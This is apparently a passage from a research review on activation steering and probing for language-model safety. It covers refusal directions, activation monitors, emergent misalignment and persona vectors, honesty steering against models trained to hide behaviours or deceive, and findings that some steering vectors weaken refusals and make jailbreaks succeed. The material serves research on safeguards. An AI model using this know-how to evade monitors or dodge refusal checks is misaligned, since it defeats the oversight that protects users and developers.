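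The team then tried four ways of steering models to catch the missed hazards. The most successful added a vector pointing from the average activation for missed hazards towards the average for detected ones. At high strength, it corrected 19 of Qwen's 79 misses but turned 4 of its 65 correct detections into misses. At a tenth of that strength, it corrected 5 misses, while a random direction corrected 7. Patching corrected 6 misses and caused 6 new ones. Steering with sparse-autoencoder features changed no outcomes, which may reflect limits of the autoencoder or the edit rather than of the model. The fourth method, used in a different model built around named medical concepts, did no better than steering with random concepts.

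These failures could also come from poor vectors or faulty code. Liu (2026) addressed this with better controls in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The study used medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got right over repeated attempts but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, a reliable but small improvement on the 66.7% from always guessing the more common type.

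Liu tried 29 steering configurations on up to 1,273 questions, and none reliably improved accuracy. Steering did change between 38% and 56% of answers in the conditions that Liu examined more closely, and the same code worked for steering refusal. Ablating the direction associated with these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while ablating random directions made almost no difference on average.

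The failure direction therefore had some effect on the answers, but it wasn't a separate error signal that one could switch off. About 88% of it overlapped with the general difference between right and wrong answers. By the same measure, the refusal direction hardly overlapped with that difference, which may be why steering it works so well. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, did little better than chance, at 54.4%. The later probe may therefore have detected a trace of a mistake already made, and changing that trace doesn't necessarily undo the mistake.

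These studies concern medical errors, so their success rates don't apply to harmful requests. But they show that a model can hold relevant information that a simple classifier can read, and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. The evidence for causal use is stronger for the harmfulness direction than for either medical signal, because adding that direction changes the model's judgements and triggers refusals.

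### Monitoring a model that no longer refuses

A probe can be useful even if steering along the same direction fails. Liu used one to decide which questions the model should leave unanswered. Keeping only the 60% of answers that the probe rated most reliable raised accuracy by 5.5 points to 72.3%. A monitor for harmful requests can similarly read the activations and pass its result to a separate system, which can block the answer whether or not the model would have refused.

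Zhao and colleagues built such a monitor, Latent Guard, which classifies a request by the cluster its activation falls into. They compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsafe content. On jailbreaks that use persuasion against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8%. On other kinds of jailbreak, the two were often comparable.

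Latent Guard did less well when Llorente-Saguer tested it on plainly worded prompts. Its AUROC was 0.959, but with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, it caught only 57.6% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 caught 93.2%. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, Latent Guard would at these rates flag 576 harmful requests and about 9,990 harmless ones in every million, so only about one alert in 18 would be correct. That might be good enough to select requests for a second check, but not to block them automatically.

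The monitor also has to detect harm rather than refusal. Yeo and colleagues trained a probe on refusal features alone, using plainly worded harmful and harmless requests, and then tested it on harmful requests that had jailbroken the model. It classified 85% of them as harmless in Gemma and 66% in Llama. The researchers counted this as a success because they wanted the probe to follow the model's behaviour. As a safeguard, such a probe would miss most of the harmful requests that the model was about to answer.

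A probe may become outdated when the model is retrained. In Gemma-3, Llorente-Saguer found that the chat version's own direction caught 75.1% of harmful prompts in that version, while a direction from the base model caught only 17.5% at the same false-alarm rate. Directions carried over much better from chat models to their abliterated versions. Llorente-Saguer tested only single, cleanly written requests in English, so these figures don't show how well the probe would work against someone trying to evade it. A company that hosts a model can run a monitor on every request, but someone who removes refusals from an open model on their own computer can leave the monitor out.

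A model can still recognise that a prompt is harmful and answer it anyway, unless a monitor or other safeguard prevents this. *SafeDepth* (2026), a study of language models that can skip layers to save computation, examined 200 harmful prompts. For 62 of them, the activations at layer 20 already indicated that the prompt was dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. Some researchers now train models to tie the harmfulness and refusal directions together, as in *HARC* (2026).

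Codestral-Mamba, a model for writing code with only light safety training, had learned to distinguish harmful requests but had little refusal behaviour for that distinction to trigger, even without any attack or edit. Bosco and Srinivasan could separate harmful from harmless requests perfectly in its best layer (AUROC 1.00), yet the model rarely refused. When they amplified its refusal direction, the output stayed the same at low strength and broke down at high strength before any refusal appeared.

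## 2025 and 2026: steering against harmful outputs

Amplifying the refusal direction did nothing useful in Codestral-Mamba, but it works in chat models with ordinary safety training, and researchers have proposed steering as a defence for them. Adding a refusal vector makes a model decline the request, which can block harmful output without changing how the model would have produced it. Trait and honesty vectors have to change the content of the answer. Steering away from a harmful trait, such as recklessness, should let the model keep answering without the trait. Steering towards honesty should make it disclose what it knows, even when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

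### Why a constant refusal vector also blocks harmless requests

Activation addition shifts harmful and harmless requests by the same amount. Suppose a model refuses when the component along its refusal direction r exceeds 2, and this component is 1 for a disguised harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Adding 3r raises the components to 4 and 3, so the model refuses both. Adding 1.5r would make it refuse only the harmful one, but real requests vary too much for one strength to separate them all.

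Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured the effects of steering toward refusal in three chat models, using seven jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions. With a constant refusal vector, Llama-3.1-8B resisted 100% of the jailbreak attempts, up from 48%. But it answered only 4% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 92.4%, and its score on GSM8K's school maths problems fell from 81% to 65%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of the dangerous-sounding questions, but its maths score fell from 96% to 1%, so the damage isn't limited to requests that resemble harmful ones.

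One remedy is to add the vector only when a request looks malicious. Conditional activation steering (CAST) does this by steering only if the activation's similarity to a reference for malicious prompts passes a threshold. In the same tests, CAST scored zero on both sets of maths problems in all three models. Sheng and colleagues think CAST misclassified the maths problems as malicious.

### AlphaSteer's learned transformation

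AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one computed from the activation itself:

x′ = x + λΔx

Here Δ is a learned matrix and λ sets the strength. The product Δx should be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones.

The null space of a set of activations is the set of all vectors perpendicular to every one of those activations. Each entry of Δx is the dot product of one row of Δ with x. If every row lies in the null space of the harmless activations, Δx is zero for those activations and steering leaves them unchanged. Within this constraint, the team uses regularised least squares, which penalises large matrices, to find a matrix that maps harmful activations to the refusal vector.

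With thousands of harmless prompts, there may be no direction perpendicular to all of their activations. The team therefore uses the directions along which these activations have the smallest components, so the protection is approximate. Suppose activations had only two entries, with harmless ones at (5, 0) and (7, 0) and a harmful one at (5, 2). A transformation that multiplies the refusal vector by half of the second entry would add nothing to the harmless activations and the full vector to the harmful one. But a new harmless request at (6, 1) would receive half the vector, and the model might refuse it.

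The table compares AlphaSteer with a constant vector. The ordinary-task score averages four results: the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answers, a comparison of its general answers with the original model's, and two maths tests.

| Model | Jailbreaks resisted: original / constant vector / AlphaSteer | Ordinary tasks: original / constant vector / AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
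| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% / 100% / 91.9% | 67.1 / 29.1 / 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% / 100% / 97.3% | 77.6 / 19.7 / 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% / 99.4% / 98.2% | 63.8 / 2.4 / 62.4 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the protection with almost no loss of performance on these tasks. Its weakest result was with Llama, which resisted only 63% of jailbreaks written in cipher. *FineSteer* (2026) criticises AlphaSteer for needing 12,000 general queries to learn the matrix, and for having finer control over when to steer than over how to steer.

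The results also suggest that harmful prompts have a component in directions that harmless prompts barely use. That component may not represent harm, since jailbreaks often have an unusual format that would also distinguish them from harmless prompts.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested whether safety steering distinguishes harmful requests from similar harmless ones. They collected 400 cases, 50 from each of eight open models, in which the model had given harmful help. For each case, they generated 19 harmful variants (such as paraphrases and translations), five harmless requests with the same structure, and five harmless requests that reused the harmful words. A good defence should make the model refuse the original and its variants but answer the ten harmless requests.

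The team tested four methods on four of the models. One method, AdaSteer, adjusts steering strength to how harmful a request appears. The table shows results for two models, with accuracy on MMLU's exam questions as a measure of general ability.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful refused / harmless answered / MMLU | Gemma-3-4B: harmful refused / harmless answered / MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.2% / 97.1% / 68.3% | 18.2% / 98.8% / 58.4% |
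| Constant vector | 88.4% / 47.8% / 62.1% | 87.1% / 28.4% / 41.2% |
| CAST | 81.5% / 70.8% / 68.2% | 58.5% / 76.8% / 57.9% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% / 65.3% / 62.5% | 87.6% / 86.7% / 54.4% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% / 73.8% / 65.8% | 65.8% / 94.8% / 48.2% |

Neither MMLU nor the share of harmless neighbours a model answers is enough on its own, because steering can lower one much more than the other. Under CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. Under AlphaSteer, Gemma's MMLU score fell by 10.2 points, but the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by only 4.

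Across the four models, AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by 2.5 to 10.3 points, a much larger drop than its original tests suggested. Different models and tasks may explain part of the gap. The null space also protects only activations like those in the sample of harmless prompts, and activations from exam questions may be different. In Llama, AlphaSteer mostly made the model refuse harmless requests that shared a harmful request's structure, and rarely those that shared only its words. The matrix therefore seems to respond partly to structure.

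CAST had small losses on MMLU, but it scored zero on maths in the AlphaSteer study. The results of this kind of gate seem to depend heavily on how researchers calibrate it.

### Steering away from a misaligned persona

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a method for finding persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, in *Persona Vectors* (2025). According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can find a vector automatically from just a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the mean activation with the trait minus the mean without it, and subtracting it should suppress the trait.

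Much of this research concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answers to unrelated questions. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broader misalignment disappeared.

Training on different harmful datasets seems to change a model's internals in similar ways. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo and colleagues, 2025) found this, according to the summary in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026). A single direction could both cause and remove the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also found a shared direction. Its explanation is that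 ordinary training tends to produce general misalignment because this fits the training data better and is more stable, although a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for this structure in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same answers through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences between the activations gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped far more than random ones would.

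Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout harmful training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing it only when the trained model was in use eliminated 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%). Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The subspace seems to matter more for learning the misalignment than for expressing it afterwards, although removal during use may be a weaker intervention.

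Removing a random subspace during training left the rate at 27.5%. This control matched the number of dimensions removed but not their share of the activation, which is usually very small for random dimensions. The difference in results may therefore partly reflect the size of the edit.

After removal during training, the coherence score of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf scored that behaviour on the same scale as misalignment, so the drop is not independent evidence of lost ability. It remains unclear whether the edit prevented only the general misalignment or stopped the model from learning the harmful behaviour altogether.

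Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, avoided this problem by using training data that taught a wanted trait and an unwanted one together. In one setup, the model learned to answer in French from examples that also gave reckless advice about extreme sports. The team compared several defences across nine such setups. One was preventative steering, another method from Chen and colleagues, which adds the unwanted trait's vector during training and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, the weights need to change less to produce it.

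On average, preventative steering gave a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than ablating the unwanted concept during training. But the confidence intervals were wide, and defences that suppressed more of the unwanted trait often lost more of the wanted one.

The reasoning behind preventative steering also explains why steering in the opposite direction can backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the push. They ran each condition only once, on one 7-billion-parameter model.

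Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends strongly on minor features of the training data. Differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once. The paper also reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Answer length can't explain the persona subspace, because Nadaf extracted it from identical answers.

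### Steering towards honesty

In April 2026, Herbster and colleagues tested whether one honesty direction could correct dishonesty from several sources. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model had made a specific mistake and a user asked about it. In one version of the prompt, they told the model to report truthfully, and in the other, they told it to deflect. They then trained a linear classifier on the resulting activations to get the direction and a threshold m between honest and dishonest activations.

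The team compared a constant vector with two methods that change a token only if its component falls below the threshold. If r is the honesty direction, one moves the component to a fixed honest target s:

x′ = x + (s − r·x)r

The other reflects it across the threshold, with α setting the strength:

x′ = x + 2α(m − r·x)r

Suppose the threshold is 1, the target is 4 and α is 1. The table shows what happens to three tokens.

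| Original component | Constant addition of 4 | Move to target | Reflect across threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

The token at 0.5 shows why reflection disturbs ordinary text less. In Llama-3.3-70B, activations from ordinary tasks lay near or below the honesty threshold, so the target method moved many of them a long way. In a comparison of general answers against the unsteered model, where 50% would mean no loss, the target method and constant addition each won about 9% of the time, while reflection won about 42%.

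The researchers then applied the same direction to Llama-3.3-70B in four new settings. MASK measures whether a model lies about things it knows when told to lie. In the game Among Us, two impostors try to deceive the other players, called crewmates, and the researchers steered only the impostors. AuditBench contains models trained to hide a behaviour, which an investigating AI agent tries to uncover. The fourth setting used a model misaligned by training on risky financial advice.

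| Test | Comparison | Move to target | Reflect across threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK honesty score | 53.6% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| Among Us games won by crewmates | 49% | 95% | 80% |
| AuditBench hidden behaviours found | About 40%, with an earlier honesty vector | About 80–90% | About 80–90% |
| MASK score of the misaligned model | 46.2% | 79.4% | 74.6% |

The MASK results are good evidence of a real effect on honesty. The Among Us results are harder to interpret, because impostors can also lose by playing badly. Crewmates won more games with the target method than with reflection, but the target method also damaged Llama's general answers more, so part of its advantage may have come from impostors playing worse.

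In the last test, steering along the honesty direction made the misaligned model more honest than the original, which had scored 56.3%. It corrected the rest of the misalignment much less, reducing the rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target method and to 20.8% with reflection.

### A large change or a widely used feature?

The honesty vector changes at most one component of each token's activation at one layer. Its success in such different settings is therefore better evidence that many later computations respond to that component than that the vector changes much of the model's representation. The vector also worked in models that had undergone further training after the team extracted it, so this training probably left the direction largely intact.

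The feature may be narrower than honesty. In every training scenario, the model had done something wrong, and the honest answer admitted it. A vector that encouraged admissions would also help on AuditBench and make impostors reveal themselves. One could test this by accusing the steered model of something it hadn't done and checking whether it confessed. MASK covers a wider range of statements, so a tendency to confess is unlikely to explain the whole result.

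The persona subspace fits the same explanation. It was present before harmful training and similar across four subjects, so a small change there could alter behaviour in all of them. It also overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, with an average cosine of 0.565. But when Nadaf removed this overlap in another experiment, the edit still prevented misalignment, so general damage to the assistant's behaviour probably doesn't explain the effect.

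If many computations use a feature, steering it should affect more than the intended behaviour. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark they first released in 2025 as *SteeringControl*. They tested five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets. They steered models against social bias and hallucination, and separately ablated refusal. They didn't test adding refusal because it was already known to cause blanket refusals.

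Steering against bias closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, and the results for hallucination depended heavily on the model and method. Average side effects on reasoning stayed below 2%, but those on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering against hallucination also shifted political opinions to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama. In one case, conditional steering against hallucination still made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

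Siu and colleagues normally discarded any vector that changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts too much, using the same limit as Arditi and colleagues. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled.

Steering can also weaken a safeguard that looks intact in ordinary tests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), vectors meant to reduce excessive refusals largely preserved models' general ability and their refusals of plainly harmful requests, but consistently made the models easier to jailbreak.

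### Removing a capability or holding it back

Steering a model during use doesn't change its weights, so the model can do everything it could before once the steering stops. Changes made during training are harder to judge, because when a model stops producing harmful output, the ability may be lost or only suppressed, as DPO suppressed toxic text in GPT-2.

Nadaf proposes testing an edited model by adding the persona vector in increasing doses and recording when misalignment returns. If the edit has removed what produces the misalignment, it should take a larger dose to bring it back than to cause it in the unedited model, and misalignment should then increase more slowly as the dose rises further.

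Nadaf applied this test after removing the persona subspace from weights that write to the residual stream. Misalignment returned at the same dose as before, 0.15, and increased slightly faster. About 97% of the persona direction extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear. A prompt related to the harmful behaviour could also bring the misalignment back. This is good evidence that the edit did not remove the misalignment, but not that removal is impossible. The edited weight directions were largely unrelated to the ones that harmful training had mainly changed.

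Nadaf stopped harmful training from changing the weight directions that misaligned models had in common. This slightly reduced the preference for misaligned answers, though the statistical evidence was borderline. The model's score for writing as a competent villain on request also fell from 9.31 to 3.50, while a similar restriction on random directions left it at 9.56. Preventing a model from becoming misaligned may therefore also reduce its ability to portray bad characters.

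A full test would combine the dose experiment with a little further training on the harmful behaviour. If the edited model relearns the behaviour much faster than a comparable model that never had it, much of the capability was probably still there. Researchers would also need to test the relevant knowledge in harmless contexts, since a model can lose the tendency to give dangerous advice but keep all the knowledge it needs to do so. None of the defences here has passed such a test, so the evidence supports the claim that they suppress harmful behaviour, but not that they remove the capability behind it.

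## 2026: how a small edit spreads through later layers

Steering directly changes the activations at one layer, and later layers turn that change into different words. In 2026, some researchers traced refusal steering through the network and found that a fairly narrow set of components carries its effect to the output. Others counted the behaviours that changed when they steered models, and found that steering one behaviour usually changed many others.

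*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) separates the edit from its spread. If researchers add αv to the activation x at some layer, the activation at the last layer is

x + αv + R(α),

where R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers write. Without steering it would be x + R(0), so the total change is αv plus the difference R(α) − R(0). The residual stream carries αv to the end, and the difference is the spread. Each entry of R(α) stays below a fixed limit, so a strong enough vector eventually outweighs everything the later layers compute. At moderate strengths the spread can exceed the edit, as in the earlier example of an MLP unit that turned a change of length 3 into a change of length 8.

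### Where attention looks and what it copies

Each attention head has two parts. The QK circuit (for queries and keys) scores the available tokens, which sets how much the head draws from each. The OV circuit (for values and outputs) determines what the head copies from them. In "The surgeon put down her scalpel", a head working on "her" might give most of its weight to "surgeon" and copy the information that it refers to a person.

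At token i, a head writes

Σⱼ aᵢⱼWxⱼ,

where xⱼ is the activation of token j, the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1, and the matrix W determines what the head copies. If steering adds the same vector s to every token, the head also writes Ws. Because the weights add up to 1, this extra term is the same wherever the head looks. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, derived the version for real models, in which normalisation rescales the extra term by a positive factor.

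They then tested how much each part matters in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. They steered the models towards refusal on 100 harmless requests and away from it on 100 harmful ones. At each step, they ran the unsteered model on the same text, saved its attention scores, and made the steered model use them. They did the same with the copied values. In two further tests, they removed only the vector's direct contribution, to the copied values in one and to the MLP inputs in the other.

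The table gives percentages for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. If steering works, the middle column should be low and the next one high.

| What the researchers froze or removed | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered | Average loss of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 / 3 / 2 | 80 / 85 / 83 | – |
| Attention scores | 3 / 14 / 7 | 74 / 70 / 70 | 8.83 points |
| Copied values | 57 / 99 / 49 | 6 / 25 / 33 | 64.00 points |
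| Direct effect on copied values | 35 / 89 / 19 | 20 / 47 / 37 | 47.00 points |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 29 / 53 / 62 | 57 / 9 / 50 | 45.17 points |

Within attention, steering clearly acts through the values the heads copy. But the MLPs matter about as much as the direct effect on those values, and Cheng and colleagues did not examine the MLPs closely. The losses add up to more than 100 points because the parts work in sequence, so breaking any one can disrupt the rest.

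The small role of attention scores may partly reflect the type of edit, since Cheng and colleagues tested only addition and subtraction. Directional ablation removes a different amount from each token, so its effect on a head depends more on which tokens the head attends to. Steering can also work through attention scores if the edit targets them directly. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) analyses a method that adds a vector to the queries, which affect only the scores, and describes the method as highly effective.

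Some of the copied terms are easy to interpret. When the researchers converted each head's Ws into the words it makes more likely, one Gemma head yielded "prohibition" and "forbidding", while the steering vector itself yielded only unrelated fragments. Another head counteracted the steering by writing the opposite of harm-related words.

### How narrow the route is

To trace how steering spreads through the model, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network of connections, each running from the output of one component to the input of another. They estimated how much each connection contributed to steering's effect on the model's choice of words, then let steering change only the most important connections and held the rest at their unsteered values. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer recovered 85% of the effect. That was 900 of 8,790 connections in Gemma, 13,500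 of 124,441 in Llama and 16,100 of 195,865 in Qwen. The remaining connections recovered almost none of the effect.

Vectors from different methods acted through nearly the same route. Besides the difference-in-means vector, the team trained two others for each of the two smaller models, one on example answers and one on preferences between answers. The cosine similarity between any two vectors for the same model was only 0.10 to 0.42, but their routes shared about 90% or more of their connections. A route found with one vector also worked for the others, while random routes of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effect. Many of the directions that control refusal may therefore feed into the same later computation.

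This is good evidence that the route is narrow for refusal steering in small models, but weaker evidence that steering leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The researchers ranked connections by their effect on the words that steering changed, so connections outside the route can still change in ways that affect other behaviours. The route also starts at the steering layer, so its width can't show how much of the model's knowledge is needed for refusal.

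The vectors kept most of their effect when the team set about 85% of their entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. With only 9 of 3,072 entries left, Llama's difference-in-means vector lost about 5% of its effect on a new set of harmful requests.

A vector with nine non-zero entries is still one direction, and individual entries have no special status, so these percentages don't make the edit any more local. The vector also kept most of its effect when 40% of its entries were dropped at random. That leaves about 60% of the original push along the original direction, so the full vector was probably stronger than necessary. But the unnecessary entries still move the activation and could contribute to side effects.

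### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the side effects of steering Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, initiative and detecting harmful intent, and found vectors that reliably controlled 47 to 52 of them in each model. They applied each vector at five strengths to up to 96 prompts. A separate model then scored every answer, about 128,000 for each steered model, from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

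Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of usable strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Some vectors affected many more behaviours than others. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering detection of harmful intent changed 9.

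The side effects probably come from a much smaller number of separate changes inside the model. A single pattern, from brief answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of their variation. For example, a model that explains more will score differently on explanation depth, initiative and concision at once. The effects had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after the researchers shuffled the data. But answer length alone explained at most 19% of the effects, and about half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed the main pattern, so the side effects involve more than one change.

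A small internal change can also lead to large differences between complete answers because differences in the text build up. Once steering changes one word, that word affects the words generated after it, so the steered and unsteered answers can become increasingly different even if the edit has little further effect.

Later layers may also make the effects of different edits more alike. *Steering Awareness* (2025) followed 18 concept vectors from layer 28 to layer 41 in a model that could detect steering. The changes they caused turned steadily towards a single direction associated with detection, at almost the same rate for every concept. No small group of attention heads was necessary for detection, since removing the top five in any layer changed the detection rate by less than 3%.

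### Similar directions can have different effects

Steering a model towards one behaviour can increase a second, even when steering towards the second reduces the first. Ong and colleagues found such opposite effects in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both effects were significant. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a longer answer has more room for caveats, while a model that keeps admitting uncertainty has less to explain.

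Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict opposite effects. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects on held-out behaviours, and the best of five variants explained 23%. The team did better by using unsteered text to estimate how changes at the steering layer carry over to a later layer. They then read the result with probes, which predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the major side effects. How later layers process an edit therefore seems to matter more than the edit's initial overlap with other directions.

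Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about refusal in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, the share of harmful requests that received unsafe answers rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering Qwen2.5-14B towards self-awareness raised the share from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

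For a jailbreak that makes the model begin its answer with a set sentence, the trait vector's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in these effects in five of the six models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed no clear relationship. Removing the refusal-direction component from the trait vectors consistently reduced their effect on safety, which is good evidence that the overlap is part of the cause.

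Yet Ong and colleagues found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not correlate positively with its effect on refusal. The studies measured different things. Li and colleagues tested harmful requests under attack, where a small push along the refusal direction can decide the outcome. Ong and colleagues scored refusal across ordinary and borderline requests, where a vector has more ways to change an answer. Li and colleagues also measured their fit on the same vectors they used to calculate it, and their statistics for Qwen2.5-3B imply only about nine vectors per model. A vector that points against the refusal direction is probably risky, but a nearly perpendicular one may be risky too.

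### Why refusal can change while knowledge scores hold steady

Refusal involves a threshold, and jailbreaks bring requests close to it. Suppose a model refuses when the component along its refusal direction exceeds 2. A plain harmful request has a component of 3, and a jailbreak lowers it to 2.2. Adding a trait vector of length 4 that has a cosine of −0.1 with the refusal direction lowers either component by 0.4. The plain request's component falls to 2.6 and the model still refuses, but the jailbroken request's falls to 1.8 and the model answers. This fits the results of Li and colleagues, in which steering typically changed the share of unsafe responses by less than 15 points without a jailbreak and often by more than 30 with one.

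A multiple-choice test of knowledge is less sensitive to the same steering. If the model strongly favours the right letter, steering can make that letter less likely without changing the answer. The test also doesn't measure tone, length, confidence or most of the other behaviours that Ong and colleagues scored. Steering can therefore change many behaviours but leave a knowledge score nearly the same, as in most of the models that Arditi and colleagues tested. Longer tasks may be more sensitive. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), ablating a refusal direction generally lowered four reasoning models' scores on harmless but difficult problems.

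Side effects also depend on the component that receives the edit. In *STR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, and found that this made them answer more harmful requests. They then replaced the MLP at the steering layer with a sparse network trained to preserve the model's normal responses to harmful requests during steering. For one type of vector, this cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded in Gemma-3-4B from 42.46% to 14.42% on new datasets, with little change in the intended effect. They had to fit a new vector to the replacement network, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that steering towards corrigibility doesn't have to weaken refusal.

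### Straight pushes through curved regions

Steering moves activations in a straight line, but the activations a model normally produces may lie along a curve. Suppose they lie on a circle of radius 10, with one belief at (10, 0) and another at (0, 10). Steering halfway from one to the other gives (5, 5), which is only 7.07 from the centre. The model doesn't normally produce this activation, so its later layers may respond unexpectedly.

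Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a curve of this kind in Llama-3.2-1B. They gave the model long lists of random numbers, and it learned to predict further numbers with about the right mean and spread. As the mean rose from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations traced this curve. They then steered the model from 300 towards 700. Halfway, the predictions should centre on 500 with the same standard deviation. Steering in a straight line made the predictions too spread out, while steering along the curve kept them much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports a similar result for questions such as which day comes four days after Monday.

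Neither study tested refusal, which may not follow a curve like those for numbers and days. But some refusal steering doesn't behave as it would if refusal followed a simple line. In *COSMIC*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tried to restore refusal in models that had little of it. A vector at its basic strength reduced harmful answers by 10 to 20 percentage points, with a minor effect on harmless requests. At two or three times that strength, an edited version of Gemma-2-9B gave more harmful answers than it did without the vector.

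Ablation can also move activations outside their usual region. If the component along some direction normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to zero is a much larger change than setting it to its average of 10. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures deletions against the normal range and finds that some go far beyond it. A strong behavioural effect may then be partly a reaction to an unfamiliar activation.

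Later layers sometimes compensate for a deletion, so the model may change considerably inside even when its output barely changes. According to earlier research reviewed in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, backup attention heads can take over from deleted ones, and components that normally oppose the deleted heads can weaken.

Researchers can check whether an edit moves activations too far from their usual region. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) measures this distance, giving more weight to directions in which activations normally vary little. An activation counts as unusual if it lies farther out than 95% of ordinary examples. Reporting this distance for refusal ablation would help distinguish the loss of a refusal signal from general disruption.

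### Directions that reverse the intended effect

Even a small part of a steering vector can have a large effect. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in which slight changes to a vector change its effect most sharply. They used the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how quickly a slope changes. They then steered with only the part of each vector that lay along its 15 sharpest directions.

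The experiments covered sentiment, flattery, toxicity and refusal at three layers in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 36 conditions. Across these conditions, steering along the sharp part pointed the wrong way on 53% to 100% of inputs. For refusal, the rate was 100% at all three layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 97% to 99% in Qwen2.5-7B and 61% to 72% in Mistral-7B.

These rates may exaggerate how often steering reversed the model's behaviour. Azizi and colleagues count an input as reversed when the unwanted first word is more likely than the wanted one, so an input could count even if the model already preferred the unwanted word before steering. Complete answers provide better evidence. In those tests, removing the sharp part improved the standard vector in all 25 conditions.

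The sharp part made up only 1% to 5% of each vector's squared length. At 5%, removing it leaves a vector whose cosine similarity to the original is √0.95, or about 0.975. Two vectors can therefore point in nearly the same direction and still have noticeably different effects.

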